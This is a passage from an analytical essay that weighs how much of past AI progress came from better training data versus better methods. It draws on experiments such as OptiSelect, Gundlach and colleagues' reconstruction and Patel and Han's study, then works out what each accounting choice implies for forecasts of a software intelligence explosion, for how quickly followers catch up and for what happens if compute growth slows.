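Making one change to the data under several recipes tests interaction more directly. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) does this with a method that chooses text during training. At every step, the method draws twice as many samples as it will use, estimates how much training on each one would reduce the model's error on a fixed set of benchmark questions, and trains on the half with the highest estimates. The estimate accounts for the optimizer because the optimizer determines how a sample would change the parameters.

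They compared five optimizers, including AdamW, a common choice, and a version of Muon, a newer one. For models with 720 million parameters, the losses on the benchmark questions were:

| Optimizer | Without selection | With selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.995 | 2.891 | 0.104 |
| Muon | 2.993 | 2.944 | 0.049 |

AdamW and Muon performed almost equally well without text selection, but AdamW was clearly better with it. Selection helped about twice as much under AdamW as under Muon. In smaller models, with 124 million parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.119 under AdamW but raised it slightly, by 0.015, under Muon. Any estimate of this selection method's benefit therefore has to specify the optimizer.

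Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the benefit of selection at a single training step:

gain = c × σ

Here σ is the spread of the estimated values among the candidate samples, and c is a constant that depends only on the fraction kept, about 0.8 when the method keeps half. If an optimizer leads to similar estimates for all the samples, σ is small and choosing among them helps little. In its ideal form, Muon ignores some differences between samples' effects on the parameters, so samples that differ only in those ways get the same estimate.

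Part of this interaction may be avoidable, because models trained with Muon did better when their training text was chosen with AdamW's estimates of each sample's value than with Muon's own. The poor result may therefore reflect how the method scored the text more than any conflict between Muon and better data.

The experiment doesn't show that selection saves compute. Scoring a sample takes as much compute as an ordinary training pass over it, and the method scores two samples for every one it uses. When Fan and colleagues compared models that had read the same number of tokens, selection did worse than ordinary training under all five optimizers. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

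It's also unclear whether a method like this counts as data or as part of the recipe. It leaves the corpus unchanged and chooses text during training, with the optimizer's help, which makes it part of the recipe. But like a filter, it works by changing which text the model learns from. It therefore has no obvious place in an experiment that varies recipes on one axis and corpora on the other.

### The same corpus throughout

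Gundlach and colleagues did the opposite of the selection experiment, training all their models on text from C4 and changing only the recipe. Their experiments therefore can't measure gains from data, but people have used them to estimate those gains by attributing to data any improvement the recipes don't explain.

Besides the shortfall already described, of 7.9× against a predicted 21.7×, Gundlach and colleagues found another when they tested four changes to the transformer alone. Together these gave 1.33× instead of the predicted 3.55×. They suggest a reason by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it, so measuring the engine's importance by that swap would overstate it. Likewise, reverting one part of a modern recipe can hurt performance more than that part originally helped.

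In both comparisons, the joint gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains, as it was for data and recipes in Patel and Han's experiment. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies combined different numbers of changes at different scales. But it's a reason to distrust any total calculated by multiplying separately measured gains.

These gains are for models at about the level of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP. To compare them with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. In the latest version of their paper they arrive at about 3,360×, made up of three parts:

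- 352× from replacing the LSTM with the transformer;
- 3.7× from training smaller models on more text with the same compute, as Hoffmann and others recommended in 2022;
- 2.6× from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale.

The second part shows that data and method can be hard to separate even with a fixed corpus. Gundlach and colleagues rightly count it as a change of method, since the improvement came from a finding about how to divide compute. But the method only works if the developer has more text to train on.

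The reconstruction's total of 3,360× falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues had already named possible causes, such as data selection, and now add errors in their extrapolation. Based on other people's work, they estimate that better datasets gave a gain of about 3×. They count this in a separate total of 75.8× for small models, but not in the 3,360×.

The 3× figure can't soundly be included in the total, because it comes from benchmarks and the 22,000× comes from perplexity. Including it would raise the total to about 10,000× and reduce the gap to 2.2×.

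The 6,930× that readers discussed on LessWrong came from the paper's first version, which left a smaller gap to the 22,000× than the latest version does. If the whole gap were credited to data, data's share of the 22,000× on a logarithmic scale would be about 12% under the first version and about 19% under the latest. The share rose because Gundlach and colleagues changed their estimate of the recipes, and they hadn't tested any other corpus in between.

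The gap could easily change again, because the 352× depends on how much faster the transformer improves with compute than the LSTM does. Small errors in that difference grow during extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference by 25% in each direction, keeping the predictions at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The gap is 45× at the bottom of that range, which would leave plenty of room for data, and disappears at the top. Until someone narrows the range, the gap can't be used to estimate data's contribution.

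### What a decisive experiment would need

Patel and Han's design is the right starting point, because it changes both the data and the recipe and measures the joint gain. Separating the two takes at least four combinations, with the old and new recipes each run on the old and new corpora. This measures the gain from data twice, once with each recipe. If the two gains agree, data's share of the joint gain is the same whichever is changed first. If they differ, the experimenters should publish both, along with the recipe and corpus they held fixed.

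Researchers would have to repeat these experiments at several scales, searching for the best settings each time. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text and fitted a scaling law to each version. Changes to the text altered every constant in the law, including the exponents that determine how quickly the loss falls with more compute. The fitted curves often crossed, so the corpus that was best at a small scale wasn't always best at a larger one.

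The best number of tokens per parameter also differed between corpora, by a factor of up to 182 at the scale of a recent large model. A fixed rule such as 20 tokens per parameter would therefore favor some corpora over others. Patel and Han avoided this by searching for the best balance of parameters and tokens at each budget, and a larger experiment should do the same.

Projections are a poor substitute for large runs. Ardalani and colleagues report, for instance, that removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and made training 100 times more efficient. They extrapolated this figure from curves with a fitted irreducible loss of 0.50 before the duplicates were removed and 0.05 after. In the fits that Gundlach and colleagues collected for other web corpora, the irreducible loss is between about 1.7 and 2.0. An irreducible loss of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model could predict almost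 every next token, which isn't plausible for ordinary text, so the 100-fold figure deserves little weight.

Small experiments are better at ranking corpora when the change in scale is modest. In *DataDecide*, which compared 25 corpora with three runs of each, results at 150 million parameters predicted which of two corpora would be better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. Eight methods based on scaling laws offered no better trade-off between accuracy and compute. Ardalani and colleagues recommend scaling curves over small experiments, but for much larger changes in scale. A forecaster who knows which corpus is better still doesn't know how much compute it saves.

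The compute required rises quickly. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 7,300 hours on an H100 chip by the earlier estimate. Four combinations with three runs each would take about 88,000 hours, and testing each combination at three model sizes would bring the total to about 260,000. A large AI company could afford that. Each run would be about a thousand times the scale Patel and Han reached, but still about 40,000 times smaller than the largest pretraining runs.

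Some researchers avoid these costs by analyzing existing models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) catalogs the architecture and data of 92 published models to estimate how design choices jointly affect performance, because changing one choice at a time is rigorous but expensive. This approach can cover far more choices than any grid of experiments, but published models rarely include an old recipe trained on new text.

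Even a well-funded experiment would be limited by the size of the old corpora. A developer can't train for long on OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens without repeating them, so a large experiment would have to include some runs with repeated text and vary the amount of text separately from its quality. It would also need several kinds of test, chosen in advance, because the best corpora for OLMES would probably differ from the best ones for coding or mathematics questions.

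Even then, the result would cover only pretraining. To include expert-written tasks, the experimenters would also have to train old and new models on old and new sets of tasks. Old models may fail nearly all of the new tasks and so learn nothing from them. The gain from data would then be zero until the recipe or the pretraining improved, and the credit given to data would depend on which change was counted first, even more than it does for web text.

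## What each accounting choice implies for forecasts

Moving a gain from "algorithms" to "data" doesn't change a forecast by itself. A forecaster who expects software progress of 3× a year can split it into about 1.6× from methods and 1.9× from data, and the two still multiply to about 3×. The split matters when the forecaster assumes the two parts have different causes. If research drives the methods and spending drives the data, a change in research affects only the 1.6× from methods.

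Most of the argument is about one such change, in which AI systems take over AI research and make it much faster.

### Five years of research in one

Suppose software progress runs at 3× a year, and better data accounts for 60% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. AI systems then start doing five years' worth of research every year. If all software progress, including the gain from data, counts as research, the developer gets five years of gains in one year, or 3⁵ = 243×.

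Another forecaster accepts these figures but thinks AI systems can't improve data any faster than people did. Five years of progress in methods gives 3^(0.4 × 5), or 9×. One year of progress in data gives 3^0.6, or 1.9×. Multiplied together, they give 3^2.6, or about 17×.

A forecaster could also assume that everything speeds up except the data that people write or label. If that data accounts for 20% of the total gain, the other 80% speeds up and the rate is 3^4.2, or about 100×.

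| What speeds up fivefold | Gain per year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Methods, while data stops improving | 9× | 3.1 years |
| Methods, while data improves at its old pace | 17× | 2.4 years |
| Everything except human-labeled data | 100× | 1.5 years |
| Everything | 243× | 1.3 years |

Holding back the human-labeled share delays a 1,000-fold gain by only about three months, while holding back all data delays it by more than a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which kinds of data work AI systems can speed up.

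Data's exact share of past progress affects a forecast only if the forecaster thinks some data work won't speed up. If everything speeds up, the forecast is 243× a year whatever the share. If no data work does, the shares calculated from Patel and Han's experiment, which ran from 52% to 92%, would give forecasts from 25× down to 4× a year.

The example also assumes that gains from methods and data multiply, which may be too generous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, describes a less favorable case in which training requires two processes, total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI systems can improve only one. If each process initially uses half the compute, even a perfect improvement to one only halves the total. If data work resembles the process AI can't improve, 17× is too high.

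### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A fixed fivefold speed-up is a simplification, because better software would also let a developer run more or smarter AI systems to do research, and they would improve the software further. This could happen without new chips. If this feedback kept speeding up progress, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion.

Whether software progress accelerates without more compute once AI automates the research depends on the returns to software R&D, written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

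Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

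Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and later ones take even less time. In the toy model, software becomes infinitely good after eight months, though in reality physical limits would prevent this. The dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. In the previous example r is about 0.6, and in this one it is about 1.7.

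Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year before slowing down.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this with figures for OpenAI after November 2022 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold). They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, so research effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1 (the familiar 3-fold). Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r just under 1.

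That figure applies only if compute and research labor both keep growing. If AI systems multiply the labor but the chips stay the same, one simple assumption is that only labor's one-third weight counts. Under that assumption, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third, and all of them fall below 1.

### Crediting researchers with purchased data

Data spending can distort r in a similar way. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort doubles every year, and its spending on expert-written tasks grows even faster. Software improves 3× a year, or 1.58 doublings. An analyst who credits all of that improvement to the researchers gets an r of 1.58 and predicts an explosion.

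But if 60% of the gain came from the extra tasks the company bought, the researchers produced only 0.63 doublings, so their r is 0.63. Progress would then keep slowing if the company automated research and kept its data fixed. The higher estimate is wrong because it assumes that whatever multiplies researchers also multiplies purchases of data.

Subtracting every data gain would be just as wrong. If researchers found a better filter, their work caused the improvement, and more researchers might find more filters. The correction applies only to gains from buying more data, and nobody knows how large those gains are.

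Estimates of r also depend on the assumed rate of software progress. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that estimates based on 3× a year are too low, because he now thinks progress is closer to 10×. He expects the change to raise r "several-fold". But 10× is only about 2.1 times as much growth as 3× on a logarithmic scale, so r should roughly double if research effort stays the same.

Even that increase depends on the assumption that researchers caused the additional progress. Ho thinks most of the gain comes from data. If purchased data explains the whole difference between 3× and 10×, then in the example above the researchers still produced 0.63 doublings a year and their r hasn't changed. Whether the higher growth rate raises the odds of an explosion therefore depends on what we assume produced it.

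Ho also gives a reason to lower r. Some measured progress came from running a few existing methods at larger scale, and that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Overall, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, though he still gives a roughly 15% chance of about five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### What the forecasting models do with data

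Most of the models have no separate place for data quality.

| Model | Where data appears | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Better data inside software; more data alongside compute | Research effort |
| Ho and Whitfill | No separate term | Research labor and experimental compute |
| Davidson's earlier model and GATE | No separate input in the AI Futures Project's description | Automated tasks and compute for research |
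| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Separate input to AI capabilities | Fixed in one version; economic output in another |

Eth and Davidson count methods for obtaining high-quality data as software. In their model, a company that automates all research automates this work too, so their position matches the 243× case. They measure research effort mainly by the number of researchers, which leaves out contractors and anything else the company pays for.

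Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4, then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because an explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware. Part of their evidence comes from outside machine learning, with central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints. A linear programming solver has no training corpus, so its progress is no evidence of how quickly AI systems could improve one. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, where the estimate is 1.4.

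Ho and Whitfill concede in a note that their model has no explicit term for data, although better capabilities depend on it. They say an explosion could be less likely if data quality plays a large role. They add that AI systems might improve data themselves by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems or helping to build reinforcement-learning environments.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes two other models, an earlier one by Davidson and GATE from Epoch AI. Both divide software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how many of them AI can do as effective compute grows. The share of automated tasks, together with the compute for running experiments and AI workers, determines the research input. An equation with diminishing returns turns that input into software efficiency, and multiplying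 software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute. This chain has no separate term for data, so gains from a better corpus count as software efficiency, and automated research would speed them up along with everything else.

### A model with a data term

Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input to AI capabilities, separate from training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In one version of their model, the amount of data is fixed and can become a bottleneck. They cite Millidge's essay in support of this possibility. They also cite contrary evidence from Ho and colleagues, who found that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, although the split behind that finding was unstable.

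Another version assumes that data grows with the economy, with a 1% rise in output raising the rate of data accumulation by 1%. More capable AI brings in more money, some of it pays for more data, and the data makes AI more capable, so data can help sustain an acceleration. A company doesn't need economy-wide growth for this, since its own revenue can pay for the data.

Neither version gives a number for data. When the authors calibrate their model, they measure research effort by staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers, and leave data out. They note that there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and ask the companies to publish the figures.

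Their calibration, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, shows how much the omission might matter. They estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes AI research about 15% more productive, those 4.5 points roughly double research effort. With software progress and research effort both growing 3× a year, the return to research is 1, so doubling the effort doubles software efficiency again, which is just enough to sustain the loop.

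They compare this 15% with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Anthropic staff reported that the company's AI model, Claude, made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, which implies a gain of about 9% per point. That is below 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

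Only the first row of the following table is theirs. The others repeat the calculation with Ho's 10× a year, with data accounting for 60% of the gain and not responding to research, or with both:

| Software progress per year | Share of gain credited to research | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 100% | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3× | 40% | 0.4 | 38% |
| 10× | 100% | 2.1 | 7% |
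| 10× | 40% | 0.8 | 18% |

Their estimate of 9% a point passes the threshold only in the third row, where software progress is fast and research gets credit for all of it. In the fourth row, total progress is just as fast, but the loop falls well short of the threshold. How data is classified can therefore reverse the answer, even when forecasters agree on the total.

An analyst could make a smaller correction by leaving the whole gain in place and adding data spending to research effort. If data takes 20% of the budget and grows 4× a year while everything else grows 3×, the return falls only from 1 to about 0.95. But this assumes the company keeps expanding its data budget. If that budget stops growing when AI systems take over research, the larger correction is closer to the truth.

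In a 2026 summary for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill list data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration in AI progress fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether AI systems can do the data work

Beren Millidge says AI's dependence on expert data has led him to expect human-level AI slightly later than he did before. He argues that if developers need carefully made examples and environments for every skill, their systems still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence must have. Covering all human knowledge this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

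The LessWrong commenter who described how AI companies build data for one missing skill after another hypothesized the opposite, that this pipeline could automate most jobs within a decade or so even if the systems learn much less efficiently than people. The pipeline is itself being automated, because AI systems already speed up the coding it needs.

The commenter also thinks models have begun to pick up skills they weren't trained on, giving the example of Claude getting better at Pokémon. If that continues, each new skill will need less new data. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies say little about their training data.

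The two sides disagree mainly about how the cost of each new skill will change. Millidge's argument works if the thousandth profession costs as much to cover as the tenth, and the reply works if the cost falls quickly, but neither side has measured it.

Automation is easiest to imagine for data filters and mixtures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point to Patel and Han about their results. He noted that many past improvements in training corpora look like things automated researchers could test by training models on different versions of the text and comparing them. In his view, even if data explains most past pretraining progress, improvements in data could still speed up a great deal once AI systems do the research.

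Such tests still use compute, even with a less compute-intensive method like the one Wang and colleagues devised. A million automated researchers would have plenty of ideas for filters, but they would have to share the chips needed to test them. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate. The earlier evidence showed that this works better for ranking corpora than for predicting how much compute each corpus will save.

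Patel and Han raise a different problem by warning that selection uses up a finite stock of web pages. If better selection could deliver a further 10-fold gain, that would take 5.6 years at the 1.51× a year they measured. If automation made research five times as fast, the gain would arrive in about 13 months, but it would be no larger, and selection would then yield no further progress.

Synthetic data might add to the stock of training data, and Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to think the gains from it are limited. They also point out that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, where developers create new tasks instead of selecting existing pages.

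Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think filtering is probably a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep producing more post-training data, possibly with help from AI systems. This partly reverses the usual intuition about which data work will speed up, because filtering is easy to automate but its gains will run out. Developers can keep adding expert tasks, though they still need people to make them for now.

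Some expert tasks need people more than others. Engineers write the graders and the copied programs in code, and coding is the part of AI research that companies have most visibly automated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the engineering side of environment building could speed up soon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system can decide what a good surgeon would do in an unusual case.

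Progress will probably be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could hold back the broad capabilities that matter to the economy more than the narrow ones that help with AI research. AI systems might then get much better at optimizing training code, where a program can check the answer, while improving slowly at work that only an expert can judge. A single figure such as 243× or 17× would not describe either kind of work well.

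### How quickly followers catch up

The classification also affects forecasts of how long a leading company keeps its lead. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and wants to match the leader's current model. If the follower gets all software progress, at 3× a year, it needs about two years. If it gets only the 40% that comes from methods, its efficiency improves by about 1.55× a year and it needs more than five years.

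Whether a gain reaches the follower depends more on who owns it than on whether it counts as data. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu dataset, while a company can keep a new optimizer secret. Exclusive expert tasks are harder to get, but a follower can gain some of their benefit through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. Ho thinks it is less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months given rapid software progress, perhaps with a lot of distillation.

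The follower's small budget also affects how much each gain helps. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scale, and they infer that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more compute. A strict data filter, by contrast, helps most when compute is scarce. So a follower with little compute might gain more from a strictly filtered public corpus than from a famous advance in architecture.

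### If compute growth slows

Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5× a year. With software progress at 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. If a shortage of power or money cut compute growth to 2× and software progress stayed at 3×, effective compute would grow 6× a year.

A forecaster who treats software progress as a steady trend over time would now expect effective compute to grow 6× a year. But if all software gains come from running existing methods at larger scale, software's logarithmic growth rate falls in proportion to that of compute. Software progress then drops to about 1.6× a year, and effective compute grows only 3.2×. If 60% of the software gain comes from data and doesn't depend on scale, while the rest comes from methods and does depend on scale, effective compute grows about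 4.7× a year.

Ho observed that models kept improving during a year when training compute barely grew, which is some evidence for the intermediate case. A slowdown would also keep strict filters useful for longer, because developers would take longer to outgrow the filtered text.

Gains from purchased data might also slow if compute growth slowed, because the same budget pays for chips and for experts. If compute growth slowed because revenue or investment had fallen, spending on data would probably slow too. But if the cause were a power shortage, a company could move money from chips to expert tasks, and data gains might even speed up.
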